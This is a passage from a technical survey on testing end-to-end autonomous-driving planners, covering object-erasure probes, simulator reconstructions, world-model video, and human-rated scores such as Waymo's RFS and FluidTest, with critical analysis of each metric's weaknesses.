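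*ReactBench-AD* checks for these other failures, but it also scores only one plan per scene, so it can't show whether a planner would react a moment later. Cercola and colleagues found that the failure persisted in reconstructed simulation, where Alpamayo 1.5 could keep replanning as it approached the obstacle.

### Removing objects instead of adding them

Erasing a real pedestrian has an advantage over inserting one, because the image that should trigger a reaction is unedited. Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians in 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore and tested six planners. The car was standing still in most of these scenes, so they also ran the planners with false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s.

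In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if adding the pedestrian moved the plan and increased the clearance by at least 0.5 m each. Only 15 cases, or 1.9 percent, met both conditions. A smaller response wouldn't count, but the median change in clearance was at most 0.03 m for every planner.

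Yang and colleagues also darkened and tinted the images to resemble night. In nuScenes scenes, erasing a pedestrian moved the planners' trajectories 23% to 47% as far as the lighting change did. A large CTS therefore doesn't show that a planner has recognized a hazard, because an edit that leaves the correct plan unchanged can move the trajectory more.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests planners without editing images. For planners that store a separate internal representation of each detected object, it deletes one representation at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. It then compares that movement with a physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car, based on the object's position, speed and type.

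In the planner SparseDrive, objects that could affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as irrelevant ones. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved it as far as a relevant one. This method can't produce visual artifacts, but it can only test objects that the planner has already detected, so it would not reveal a planner's failure to detect a hole in the road.

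Guo and colleagues also warn against tests that a method passes by construction. For example, a test might delete irrelevant objects and check whether the plan changes, to see if the planner ignores them. A repair that has already deleted those objects gets a perfect score even if it fixed nothing, so Guo and colleagues insert a new irrelevant object instead.

One of Luo and colleagues' experiments has a similar weakness. They had a VLM choose among five driving strategies for the edited scenes, and its accuracy rose from 51.9 to 70.7 percent when it received warnings from another VLM. The model that wrote the warnings had access to the benchmark's list of hazard types, so the gain may be smaller for hazards not on the list.

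Erasing objects would also work on CODA-LM, because the method needs neither a recorded drive nor the car's speed. A tester could erase the cones from a photograph, have LaViPlan draw a path on the original and edited versions, and check whether the path still curves without them. Erasing a similar patch of empty road would show how much the editing itself changes the path. This test could show whether LaViPlan responds to hazards, but not whether its new path is safe.

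## Rebuilding rare scenes so that a planner can drive them

Even when a planner's path responds to a hazard, the path alone doesn't show whether the car would get past it safely. A more direct test is to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the planner drive through it. The simulator can record whether the car hit anything and how far it got, so testers can judge the planner without a recorded path to compare against. They still need evidence that the rebuilt scene behaves like the real one.

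### Simulations from dashcam video

Test fleets record few work zones, but ordinary drivers film many. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned the videos behind ROADWork into scenes for a simulator. Their software works in several steps:

1. It locates the camera in each frame by matching the video to nearby street-level photographs, as for ROADWork's paths. Here each position keeps its time, so the result is a trajectory.
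2. It estimates the distance to everything in each frame.
3. It detects and tracks vehicles, cones and other objects, and places them in the scene as 3D boxes.
4. It combines the boxes and the trajectory with a road map, in the format of an existing simulator called nuPlan.

The method needs the street photographs to work reliably. On nuScenes recordings, where the true positions are known, it succeeded in only 43 percent of scenes without the photographs and in all of them with the photographs. With them, it also got distances right to within about 0.3 percent. The whole trajectory could still be 3 to 9 m from its true place on the map, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane.

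The software recovered 4,244 scenes in 17 US cities from 4,375 videos. Every driver had got through without incident, so a faithful simulation should rate their driving highly. Ghosh and colleagues replayed each recorded drive in the simulator and kept the 2,201 scenes where the drive scored above 90 out of 100. Some of the rejected scenes probably have map errors. In others, the driver may have broken the simulator's rules for a good reason, so the check may remove some of the most unusual work zones.

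In the resulting closed-loop benchmark, planners receive the map and the positions of all objects instead of camera images. None of the planners in this table had trained on these work zones.

| Planner | Type | Score | Collisions (%) | Score if all mapped lanes count as drivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8 | 30.9 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5 | 43.0 |
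| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | **2.2** | 57.4 |
| Pluto with safety rules | Hybrid | **57.5** | 4.7 | **68.8** |

The low scores were mainly due to the layout of the work zones rather than traffic, since removing all moving road users hardly changed the scores. After training on scenes from all the cities, PlanTF only came close to the score of the untrained Diffusion Planner.

The simulator scores planners by rules on collisions, progress and comfort instead of by the recorded path, but the main score still depends partly on that path. It counts only the lane segments that the human driver used as drivable, so a planner that finds another safe way through loses points. The last column shows scores without this restriction, but they treat a closed lane as open road unless a labeled object blocks it.

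Planners that need camera images, such as LaViPlan, can't drive in this benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues provide an open-loop test for them that uses the recovered trajectories as ground truth. Fine-tuning the planner OneVL on 3,732 work-zone scenes lowered its ADE on 512 others from 1.39 to 0.81 m. Its average sideways error fell from 0.31 to 0.11 m, so most of the remaining error is in how far the car travels along the road. This is evidence that a planner can learn from dashcam video where to drive in a work zone, though a lower ADE doesn't necessarily mean safer plans.

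### Photorealistic scenes with inserted vehicles

A camera-based planner can drive in a simulation only if the simulator can render what the car's cameras would show wherever the car goes. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) does this with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a scene from recorded images and can render it from new positions. In each cycle, the simulator renders the images, the planner returns a trajectory, a controller turns that into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car.

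The scenarios imitate European crash-avoidance tests. A vehicle stands in the car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side, and will hit the car after about four seconds if the car doesn't react. The original driver never met this vehicle, so the recorded drive can't serve as a standard. A run scores 5 if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise it scores

$$4\times\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

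where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A planner that brakes from a 15 m/s impact to a 6 m/s impact gets 2.4.

The first results were poor. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniAD | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
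| VAD with UniAD's avoidance step | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |

The braking rule used UniAD's own detections and stopped for anything less than two seconds ahead. It handled stationary vehicles much better than UniAD did, so UniAD's perception was good enough for the task. UniAD normally includes a step that pushes its trajectory away from predicted obstacles, and without it the average collision rate rises from 69 to 89 percent. *LaWanle* (2026) repeats the 89 percent figure without mentioning that the step was turned off.

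Newer planners crash less often, but for the same reason. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 28.0 percent for SparseDrive and 37.5 percent for DiffusionDrive. In 95.9 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle. After each planner was fine-tuned on 50 generated scenes, the rates fell to 12.2 and 19.2 percent.

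The planner needed a correct path to learn from in each of those 50 scenes, but no human had driven them. Seyam and colleagues therefore had a program search for an escape path that avoids the attacker and everyone else, stays on the road and is physically possible. They discarded the 15 percent of attacks for which the program found no escape after a one-second reaction time. A similar search could show that a test scene has at least one acceptable solution when there is no recorded drive to show it.

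#### HUGSIM

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small colored blobs and renders fast enough for real-time driving. It rebuilds more than 70 recorded sequences from four datasets and turns them into over 400 scenarios. The inserted vehicles come from scans of real cars, so they look right from every side. In the hardest scenarios, the simulator predicts where the planner's car is heading and steers some of these vehicles as close to it as possible.

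At each time step, HUGSIM checks for collisions (NC), leaving the road (DAC), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), much as PDMS does. It also counts collisions with buildings, fences and vegetation, by checking how many of the scene's blobs are inside the car's outline. The HD-Score multiplies the average over all $T$ steps by the share of the route that the car completed, $R_c$:

$$\mathrm{HD}=R_c\times\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{NC}_t\,\mathrm{DAC}_t\,\frac{w_1\mathrm{TTC}_t+w_2\mathrm{C}_t}{w_1+w_2}$$

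Zhou and colleagues left the PDMS measure of progress out of the HD-Score because it depends on a rule-based planner's standard of good driving, and several driving styles may be acceptable. The formula doesn't refer to a human drive, so Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, chose HUGSIM to test ZTRS, a planner trained on rule-based rewards instead of human examples. ZTRS scored 66.9 out of 100 in easy scenarios and 9.8 in extreme ones. In November 2026, *Latent-WAM++* reported an average HD-Score of 30.1 over 436 scenarios, with 47.0 percent of the route completed.

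A safe stop can get an HD-Score only slightly higher than a crash. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road 40 percent of the way along the route. A car that stops behind it and waits scores at most 0.40. A car that hits it, ending the run, can still score 0.36 if only the last 5 of its 50 steps score zero. Collisions should therefore be reported separately for hazards that require stopping. Closed-loop scores can mislead in other ways too, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) argues about the Bench2Drive benchmark.

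#### How faithful are the reconstructions?

Along the original route, testers can compare rendered images with real ones, and Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both planners on each. UniAD's error after three seconds rose from 1.16 m with real images to 1.24 m with rendered ones, and VAD's rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m. In most of the edited scenes, the planners also detected the inserted vehicle when it was close, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain most of the crashes.

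The comparison is harder once the car leaves the original route, because no photograph exists from its new position. Both simulators produce visible errors far from the recorded viewpoints and very close to objects, where a car swerving around a hazard ends up.

They also cover few of CODA's hazards. Neither renders pedestrians well, because both assume that moving objects are rigid, and they insert only vehicles, not dogs, debris or cones. NeuroNCAP's vehicle model also ignores friction, potholes and gravel, so a car brakes as well on gravel as on dry asphalt.

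### Generating the video instead

In this field, a world model is a neural network that takes recent camera frames and a planned movement and generates the frames the cameras would record next. It doesn't need a separate reconstruction of each scene, and it can show things that are hard to represent as boxes on a map, such as spray from a street sprinkler or a damaged road surface.

*Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, Drive-WM, which generates video for all six nuScenes cameras. The model generated a future for each of several candidate trajectories. Object and lane detectors then measured how close the car came to other road users and the curb, and whether it kept to its lane. A reward based on these measurements replaced the recorded path as the basis for choosing a plan. When the planner VAD received random route commands, its collision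 rate was 0.93 percent. Choosing among three commands by reward lowered this to 0.26 percent, close to the 0.22 percent with the correct command. However, the reward can account for a hazard only if the detectors recognize it in the generated video, which is doubtful for the unfamiliar objects in CODA.

Wang and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on images generated from half a meter to the side of the recorded position, to see how VAD performs when the car isn't where a good driver would be. Its collision rate rose from 0.22 to 1.59 percent. Fine-tuning on generated videos, with trajectories leading back to the lane, reduced it to 0.91 percent, still about four times the normal rate.

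In current systems, the planner's movements affect what it sees next. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a simulation starts with recorded video from before an event. The planner chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the planner responds to them. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model that produces seven camera views four times a second on two graphics processors, which is fast enough for some planners to drive in real time.

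*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) provides the best evidence that such a simulation can predict real driving. It compares six versions of a planner in generated scenes and in real vehicles. The correlation between the two was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, and the versions ranked in the same order in both settings. The negative sign presumably means that a high score in one test corresponds to a low failure rate in the other. With only six versions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the strength of the weaker correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Late braking is also a common fault, and a model that reproduces it well might still simulate a rare hazard, such as a mattress on the highway, inaccurately.

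### Generated scenes that barely respond

If a planner brakes, a parked car ahead should stay farther away than it would have at the original speed. In *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*, Feng and Ao (2026) tested whether this happens in generated video. This is hard to test because nobody recorded what the camera would have shown if the driver had braked.

Researchers used real recordings to check the rebuilt scene when the simulated car changed speed or moved sideways. At half speed, the simulated car takes 24 frames to reach the place the real car reached in 12, so the real image and lidar data from frame 12 show how far away stationary objects should be. For sideways movement, they used stereo cameras, whose right lens records what a car 0.54 m farther right would see.

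They then calculated the scene response $\alpha$, the share of the true change in distance that appears in the generated video:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum\Delta\hat d\,\Delta d}{\sum(\Delta d)^2}$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the real difference in a point's distance between two plans, and $\Delta\hat d$ is the same difference in the generated videos. Suppose a parked car should be 10 m away at the original speed and 16 m away at half speed. If it appears at 10 m and 11.2 m in the generated videos, $\alpha$ is 1.2/6, or 0.2.

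The table shows results for five published models on the KITTI dataset. The first column compares the distance the generated camera traveled at half speed with the planned distance.

| Model | Camera distance | Scene response at half speed | Scene response at 1.5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Vista | 0.53 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Epona | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
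| Orbis 2 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GEM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Real video | 1 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.66–0.71 |

Real video scores below 1 because the software that estimates distances from images compresses those distances. Even allowing for this, the models reproduced at most about a third of the response in real video. For the sideways shift, no model scored above 0.23, while real stereo images scored 0.99.

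DrivingWorld's camera traveled almost exactly the commanded distance, so a test that checks only the camera's path would give it a good result. The usual test can fail to detect even a camera that doesn't follow the command, because it reconstructs the camera's path from the video and then stretches or shrinks that path to fit the commanded one before calculating the ADE. If the command was to drive 10 m straight ahead and the camera covered 20 m, shrinking the path by half removes the error. Feng and Ao tried this score on real videos that followed a speed command to different degrees, and it did not improve as the videos followed the command more closely. Without the rescaling, the error fell from 4.6 to 0.5 m as they did.

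The models respond weakly to the plan because they take the layout of the scene mostly from the preceding frames. When Feng and Ao gave DrivingWorld real frames that matched the half-speed plan, its response rose from 0.19 to 0.61. When they kept those frames but changed the command back to the original speed, the response stayed at 0.61. Relying on past frames causes little error in ordinary driving data, because the past speed usually predicts the next few seconds well.

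The errors can make a planner under test look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If the planner brakes, the obstacle may still approach almost as fast as before, so the simulation could record a crash that braking would have prevented in reality. If the planner speeds up, the obstacle may not come close enough, making a dangerous plan look safe.

#### Other road users

Feng and Ao measured stationary parts of the scene, so their results don't measure how well other road users respond. Those reactions are harder to check, because no recording shows what another driver would have done if the car had behaved differently. They are also harder to learn, because careful drivers pull out in front of a van mostly when it is far away or already slowing. A model trained on their recordings may learn that vans make room whenever a car pulls out, and generate a van that brakes in time for a reckless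 planner. The model may also continue the van's earlier movement, because that is usually right. In both cases, the van behaves wrongly even though the camera can follow the commanded path exactly.

Feng and Ao's repair, ReTime-Compose, improves the stationary scene but not the reactions of other vehicles. It generates one drive at the original speed, shifts the frames to the positions in the new plan, and has the model fill in the gaps. The response to the sideways shift rose to between 0.93 and 1.04 on KITTI with Epona. At half speed, the response rose from 0.24 to 0.48 on the validation set, compared with 0.73 for real video. Other vehicles keep their movements from the first generated drive, so a car behind would not brake when the planner does.

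The road users in HUGSIM and NeuroNCAP are simpler, but testers know how they behave. NeuroNCAP's vehicle follows a fixed course, and some vehicles in HUGSIM yield according to a published car-following rule. A tester can judge whether that behavior is realistic and change it if it isn't.

### What a simulated crash can establish

A simulator can check, without a judge, whether the car's outline overlapped an obstacle. That result applies to the real road only if the simulation is faithful in the ways that matter for that crash.

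Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that generated scenes need more proof than reconstructed ones, because a reconstruction can be checked at least partly against the recording it came from. They propose five levels of evidence:

- **L0:** the video looks realistic.
- **L1:** different actions lead to correspondingly different videos.
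- **L2:** within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, the scene reacts as the real world would, and the model refuses to simulate anything else.
- **L3:** testers can tell whether the simulator or the planner caused a failure.
- **L4:** within the stated conditions, good results in simulation predict good results on the road.

They tested Vista and Epona at the lower levels, and the model with the more realistic video was worse at following actions. The Xiaomi comparison provides the kind of evidence L4 requires, but only for two ordinary faults. For rare hazards, L2 is already a serious obstacle. A world model is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, so one that met L2 might have to refuse to generate many of the scenes testers most want.

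None of the three routes can start from a CODA image alone.

| Route | What replaces the recorded path | What a CODA image lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam reconstruction | Simulator rules on collisions, road area, progress and comfort | Video, a location, nearby street photographs and a map |
| Photorealistic reconstruction | Collisions and impact speed, or the HD-Score | Images from many positions, camera calibration, speed and a route |
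| World model | Distances and collisions measured in generated video | Earlier frames, the car's motion and usually other camera views |

The scenes in the original CODA's nuScenes images are the easiest to rebuild, because researchers can look up the full recordings and both photorealistic simulators already work with that dataset. For many of the ONCE images, researchers could try to rebuild the scenes from the original camera and lidar recordings. In both cases, they would also recover the recorded drive, which they could replay to check the simulation before testing a planner.

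A world model could come closest to working from the photograph alone by inventing the missing speed and motion, but the test result would then depend on what the model invented. Given a photograph of a dog at the roadside, one model might generate a dog that stays there and another a dog that runs into the road, so the same planner could pass the first test and fail the second.

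## Structured human ratings of trajectories

A simulator can count collisions, but people are needed to judge whether stopping in the lane was sensible or too timid. Oh's inspection of LaViPlan's paths was weak evidence partly because one person judged selected pictures without written criteria. Other teams have organized human judgment more carefully by choosing the moment that raters judge, writing down what counts as a fault, and turning the answers into a score.

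### Three rated trajectories per scene

Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset of rare driving situations, for a competition in 2025 and described it in a paper that October. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds in 11 groups, including construction, cyclists and vehicles cutting in. The group closest to CODA, foreign object debris, covers animals, furniture and broken glass on the road, as well as floods and fires. In the paper, Xu and colleagues estimate that the situations in the dataset make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the competition, gives 0.003 percent, but the mileage counts in the paper support the higher figure.

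Waymo released the ratings for the 479 validation segments and keeps those for the 1,505 test segments secret. A team can submit plans for the test set only six times in 30 days, which limits the selection on test results that weakened LaViPlan's safety score. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

The labelers work through each segment in three steps:

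1. They watch the video and choose the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and usually keeps fewer than 12. The labelers pick three, at least one of which must be good driving.
3. They rate each of the three from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting points for faults.

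| Criterion | Typical faults | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking traffic law, ignoring emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Sudden, needless or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes, overreaction | 1 |

Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complained in *DriveCritic* that nobody outside Waymo could tell what separates a 7 from an 8. The rubric in the WOD-E2E paper only partly explains the difference. A trajectory with a single safety fault keeps 8 points, and so does one that both brakes needlessly and hesitates. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, and they decide how much. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the lowest safe and feasible rating, yet a trajectory can lose 2 points for safety and stay above it.

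The choice of moment also makes the test easier. The planner receives the car's motion over the past four seconds, and in the chosen frame the car has just started to brake or change lanes, so the planner may be able to infer the right response from that motion. Planners in ExceptionDrive had the opposite problem, because their motion history came from a driver who had no hazard to respond to.

### From ratings to a score

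A new planner's trajectory will rarely match a rated one exactly, so the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) gives it the rating of a nearby trajectory and lowers that rating if the match is poor. RFS compares positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular trust region around it, and a plan inside that region receives the full rating. If the rated trajectory's initial speed is 11 m/s or more, the region extends 4 m forward and back and 1 m to each side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m forward and back and 1.8 m to each side at 5 seconds. These distances shrink linearly at lower initial speeds, down to half their size below 1.4 m/s.

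For rated trajectory $k$ with rating $r_k$, let $m_k$ be the larger of the two errors, each divided by its tolerance:

$$m_k(t)=\max\left(\frac{x}{a},\ \frac{y}{b}\right)\qquad\qquad s_k(t)=r_k\times 0.1^{\max(m_k(t)-1,\,0)}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the errors along and across the direction of travel at time $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are the tolerances for each. A plan that misses by twice the tolerance keeps a tenth of the rating. The final score takes the best match at each time, averages the two times and never falls below 4:

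$$\mathrm{RFS}=\max\left(4,\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{3,5\}}\max_k s_k(t)\right)$$

Suppose a car is driving at 11 m/s and a box 0.8 m wide lies in the middle of its lane, 30 m ahead. Positions again give the distance ahead and the distance to the left, in meters.

| Trajectory | Rating | At 3 s | At 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the box on the left | 10 | (31, 2.0) | (51, 2.0) |
| Brake to a stop | 7 | (19.5, 0) | (20.2, 0) |
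| Drive straight on | 2 | (33, 0) | (55, 0) |
| Planner's trajectory | – | (32, 0.8) | (53, 0.8) |

At 3 seconds, the planner's car is 1.2 m to the right of the trajectory rated 10. This exceeds the 1 m tolerance by 0.2, so the score is $10\times 0.1^{0.2}=6.3$. At 5 seconds, the same error is within the 1.8 m tolerance, so the score is 10. The average is 8.2, but a car 1.8 m wide following this path would hit the box.

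Waymo's competition page describes a different rule, under which a plan takes the rating of the closest trajectory rather than the best match. Relative to the tolerances, the planner's trajectory is closer to driving straight on at both times, so it would score 2. The floor of 4 would not raise that score, because the page applies it only to plans outside every trust region. The same plan therefore gets a good score or a very low one, depending on which of Waymo's two descriptions the scoring program follows. Under the paper's formula, trajectories rated below 4 hardly affect any score, although Xu and colleagues included unsafe examples to mark the limits of good driving.

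The floor of 4 also gives different bad plans the same score. In one of Waymo's examples, all three rated trajectories turn left, but the planner turns right and scores 4. A plan that drove into oncoming traffic, away from every rated trajectory, would also score 4.

### How much a high RFS means

Xu and colleagues plotted RFS against ADE for 19 leaderboard submissions and found only a mild relation. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 m, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had an RFS near the top despite a worse ADE than many. *VL-DPO* (2026) reported a similar pattern in a single model. After fine-tuning on the top-rated trajectories, the model's average RFS rose from 7.08 to 7.86, while its ADE fell only from 3.19 to 3.07 m.

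Xu and colleagues conclude that ADE alone isn't enough. The results support that, but they show only that ADE and RFS measure different things, not that RFS is the better measure of safety. On the leaderboard, ADE is the distance to the top-rated trajectory rather than to the recorded drive, so both scores depend on the same human ratings. Some of the disagreement between them must therefore come from RFS's tolerances, its floor and its use of the other two trajectories.

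Better evidence comes from the Waymax simulator. Xu and colleagues made the simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and scored the outcome on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar measures. Choosing by rating found the simulator's best trajectory 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for choosing by ADE and 33 percent for choosing at random among three. This supports the ratings, but it doesn't test the step in which a new plan is given the rating of a neighboring trajectory, which is the step that let the planner in the example hit the box. Like PDMS, the simulator needs labeled objects, so this check may leave out the hazards that are hardest to label.

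The reliability of the ratings is harder to assess because neither the WOD-E2E paper nor its supplement reports how often two raters gave the same trajectory the same rating.

Leading planners now differ very little in RFS. *Poutine* (2025), which describes the winner of the 2025 competition, reports that the recorded drives score 8.13 on the validation set and an early version of the planner scores 8.12. The planner may drive as well as the recorded drivers, or RFS may measure driving skill poorly, with the recorded drives losing almost two points because the three rated trajectories often leave out a good response. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists SimWAM among the ten best published methods, with 7.84 on the test set. In *ReactBench-AD*, SimWAM was among the planners that almost never stopped in time for real stationary vehicles, though the two tests may have used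 differently trained versions.

The leaderboard score is an equally weighted average over the 11 groups of scenes. It does not separately show a planner's results on debris, which would be the most relevant to CODA.

Researchers also use RFS to train planners. Poutine's RFS on the test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99 after reinforcement learning with RFS as the reward. Guan and colleagues warn that planners trained this way can overfit to a metric's thresholds, and that preference labels depend on how the raters were instructed. The box example shows how overfitting could happen. Moving the planned trajectory 0.2 m farther left would raise its score from 8.2 to 10, but the car would still hit the box. Clearing the box would take another 0.3 m, which would not raise the score further.

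### Grading against labeled maneuvers

KITScenes LongTail, a German dataset of 1,000 rare scenarios, uses a Multi-Maneuver Score (MMS) that also compares a plan with three reference trajectories. Each reference belongs to one of five categories and gets that category's fixed score, rather than an individual human rating.

| Category | Where the reference comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | The recorded drive | 10 |
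| Wrong speed | The recorded drive, made 20 percent faster or slower | 7 |
| Neglects the instruction | Drawn by hand, for instance turning left when told to turn right | 4 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | Drawn by hand | 1 |
| Crash | Drawn by hand | 0 |

In the first three categories, a plan loses a point if its jerk is more than 44 percent above the reference's. It loses another if its path is much more winding, measured as path length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.

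The similarity $s$ between a plan and a reference is 1 if the plan ends within a tolerance that depends on speed, and it falls to 0 at twice that tolerance. With $r$ the score of the most similar reference after any comfort deduction, and $p$ the deduction itself, the score is

$$\mathrm{MMS}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the plan doesn't fit the car's current motion}\\ r & \text{otherwise, if } r\le 1 \text{ and } s\ge 0.4\\ s\,r & \text{otherwise, if } s\,r\ge 3.5-p\\ 3.5-p & \text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$

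In an example from *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, a smooth plan most resembles the wrong-speed reference, with a similarity of 0.75, so it scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

Unlike Waymo's ratings, the fixed categories make the designers' value judgments explicit. A reader can see that a plan loses three points for driving 20 percent too slowly, and can object that slowing down more than the recorded driver did may be wise near a hazard. The score is also less permissive than its name suggests, because only a plan close to the recorded drive can score above 7. It therefore depends on that recording more than RFS does.

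Plans that resemble no reference get 3.5, for much the same reason that RFS has a floor. Each scene has only three references for five categories, so many scenes have no crash reference, and a plan that crashes in a way nobody drew can still get 3.5. Seven driving models had mean scores between 2.74 and 5.06. The paper takes a mean of about 4 to show that the typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction, since that category scores 4. But the medians were 3.5 for five of the models and 2.5 for the other two, which are the scores for an unmatched plan without and with a comfort deduction. The typical plan therefore seems to have matched no reference well enough, so its safety is unknown.

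MMS does correlate moderately with scores from simulated driving, so it contains some information about how a planner drives.

### Asking what the planner made worse

Many people find it easier to compare two things than to score either one. Song and colleagues therefore showed pairs of NAVSIM trajectories, one of them the human driver's, and asked which was better. The main author labeled all 1,166 test pairs alone, so agreement between raters can't be measured, and discarded those that were too ambiguous. This author preferred the human drive in 91.7 percent of pairs that traded lane keeping against progress and in 60.4 percent of pairs that differed only in progress.

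In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had several raters make this kind of comparison. In their method, FluidTest, each rater sees the planner's trajectory and the recorded one drawn on the same camera images, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the planner adds a threat that the recorded drive doesn't have. Threats include possible future risks as well as immediate collisions, and Sun and colleagues derived 32 kinds from California's driver's handbook. AI agents then sort the flagged plans into these kinds, and people decide the cases that the agents can't.

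The team used 151 of WOD-E2E's 479 validation scenes. It removed scenes whose future was obviously uncertain, scenes in which the recorded car kept a constant velocity, and scenes where camera errors misplaced the drawn trajectories. Five people, three of them researchers on the project, labeled the plans produced by the team's own reimplementation of Poutine.

All three researchers' labels overlapped in 79.31 percent of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

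$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs of raters who agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The two published figures fit together if "overlap" means that all three gave the same answer. In the remaining scenes two of the three agree, which is one pair out of three, so $P$ is 86.2 percent. A kappa of 0.7145 then implies that $P_e$ is about 52 percent, a plausible value for yes-or-no answers. The researchers thus achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement over chance, which is good for such an open question. Sun and colleagues left out scenes that raters marked as unsure, however, and including them would probably lower the figure.

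The two raters from outside the project were less consistent. They had trouble imagining the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. Two of the three researchers had also been inconsistent at first, but improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions. The outside raters didn't get this training, so outsiders may still be able to learn the task. Agreement therefore depended on teaching raters a particular idea of what a threat is.

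Labeling is fast once people have learned it. Sun and colleagues report average times of 5.3 and 6.9 seconds per plan in different parts of their paper, and at either speed one person can label all 151 plans in under 20 minutes. Working this fast leads to some mistakes. Some of the disagreements they show arose because a rater missed a small deviation toward traffic cones or across a double yellow line.

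### Threats in half of all plans

FluidTest flagged added threats in at least half of each planner's trajectories. VMA is the team's own planner, and RAP is a published one. The middle columns of the table give the share of scenes with each kind of fault.

| Planner | ADE over 5 s (m) | Collision threats (%) | Right-of-way or signal threats (%) | Poor driving quality (%) | Any added threat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
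| Poutine | **2.44** | 17 | 10 | 33 | 65 |
| VMA | 2.46 | 16 | **7** | **28** | 53 |
| RAP | 2.62 | **9** | 12 | 29 | **51** |

Poutine stayed closest to the recorded drives and added the most threats, while RAP strayed farthest and added the fewest. With 151 scenes, the gap between VMA and RAP is about three plans and could easily be chance, but the gap between Poutine and RAP is probably real.

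"Threat" is a strong word for much of this. The largest category, driving quality, includes crawling or drifting sideways for no reason and hesitating during a merge. Poutine's six category rates add up to exactly 65 percent, so few of its plans can count in more than one category, and about half of its flagged plans are flagged only for poor driving quality. Without those, roughly a third of its plans would be flagged.

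Sun and colleagues also describe the results as a large gap between AI planners and human driving. But the recorded drive scores perfectly by definition, because it can't add threats relative to itself. Measuring the gap would require recording a second good driver in the same scenes and having raters judge that drive in the same way. Some of the recorded drives may also be autonomous rather than human.

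### The case against RFS

Sun and colleagues divided the scenes into ten bins by RFS and found that plans added threats in 40 percent of the scenes in the top bin. Overall, the three planners added threats in 51 to 65 percent of scenes, so a high score makes a plan that the raters would accept more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If the bins are equally full, the top one holds only about 15 scenes, and its true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 68 percent.

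Three plans with a perfect RFS of 10 show how the two methods differ. In the first, VMA turns left but heads for the edge of the road, and the RFS formula doesn't penalize the error because its tolerances are too generous on a tight curve. In the other two, the fault is already in the trajectory that Waymo's raters gave a 10. One fails to yield to a cyclist, and the other creeps into an intersection where the recorded car stayed put. Waymo's raters could watch what the cyclist and the crossing traffic did next, whereas FluidTest's raters saw only the second before the decision, along with the recorded trajectory. FluidTest's raters may therefore have flagged a risk that Waymo's raters knew would come to nothing. Which judgment is better depends on whether a plan's safety should be judged by what happened or by what could have happened.

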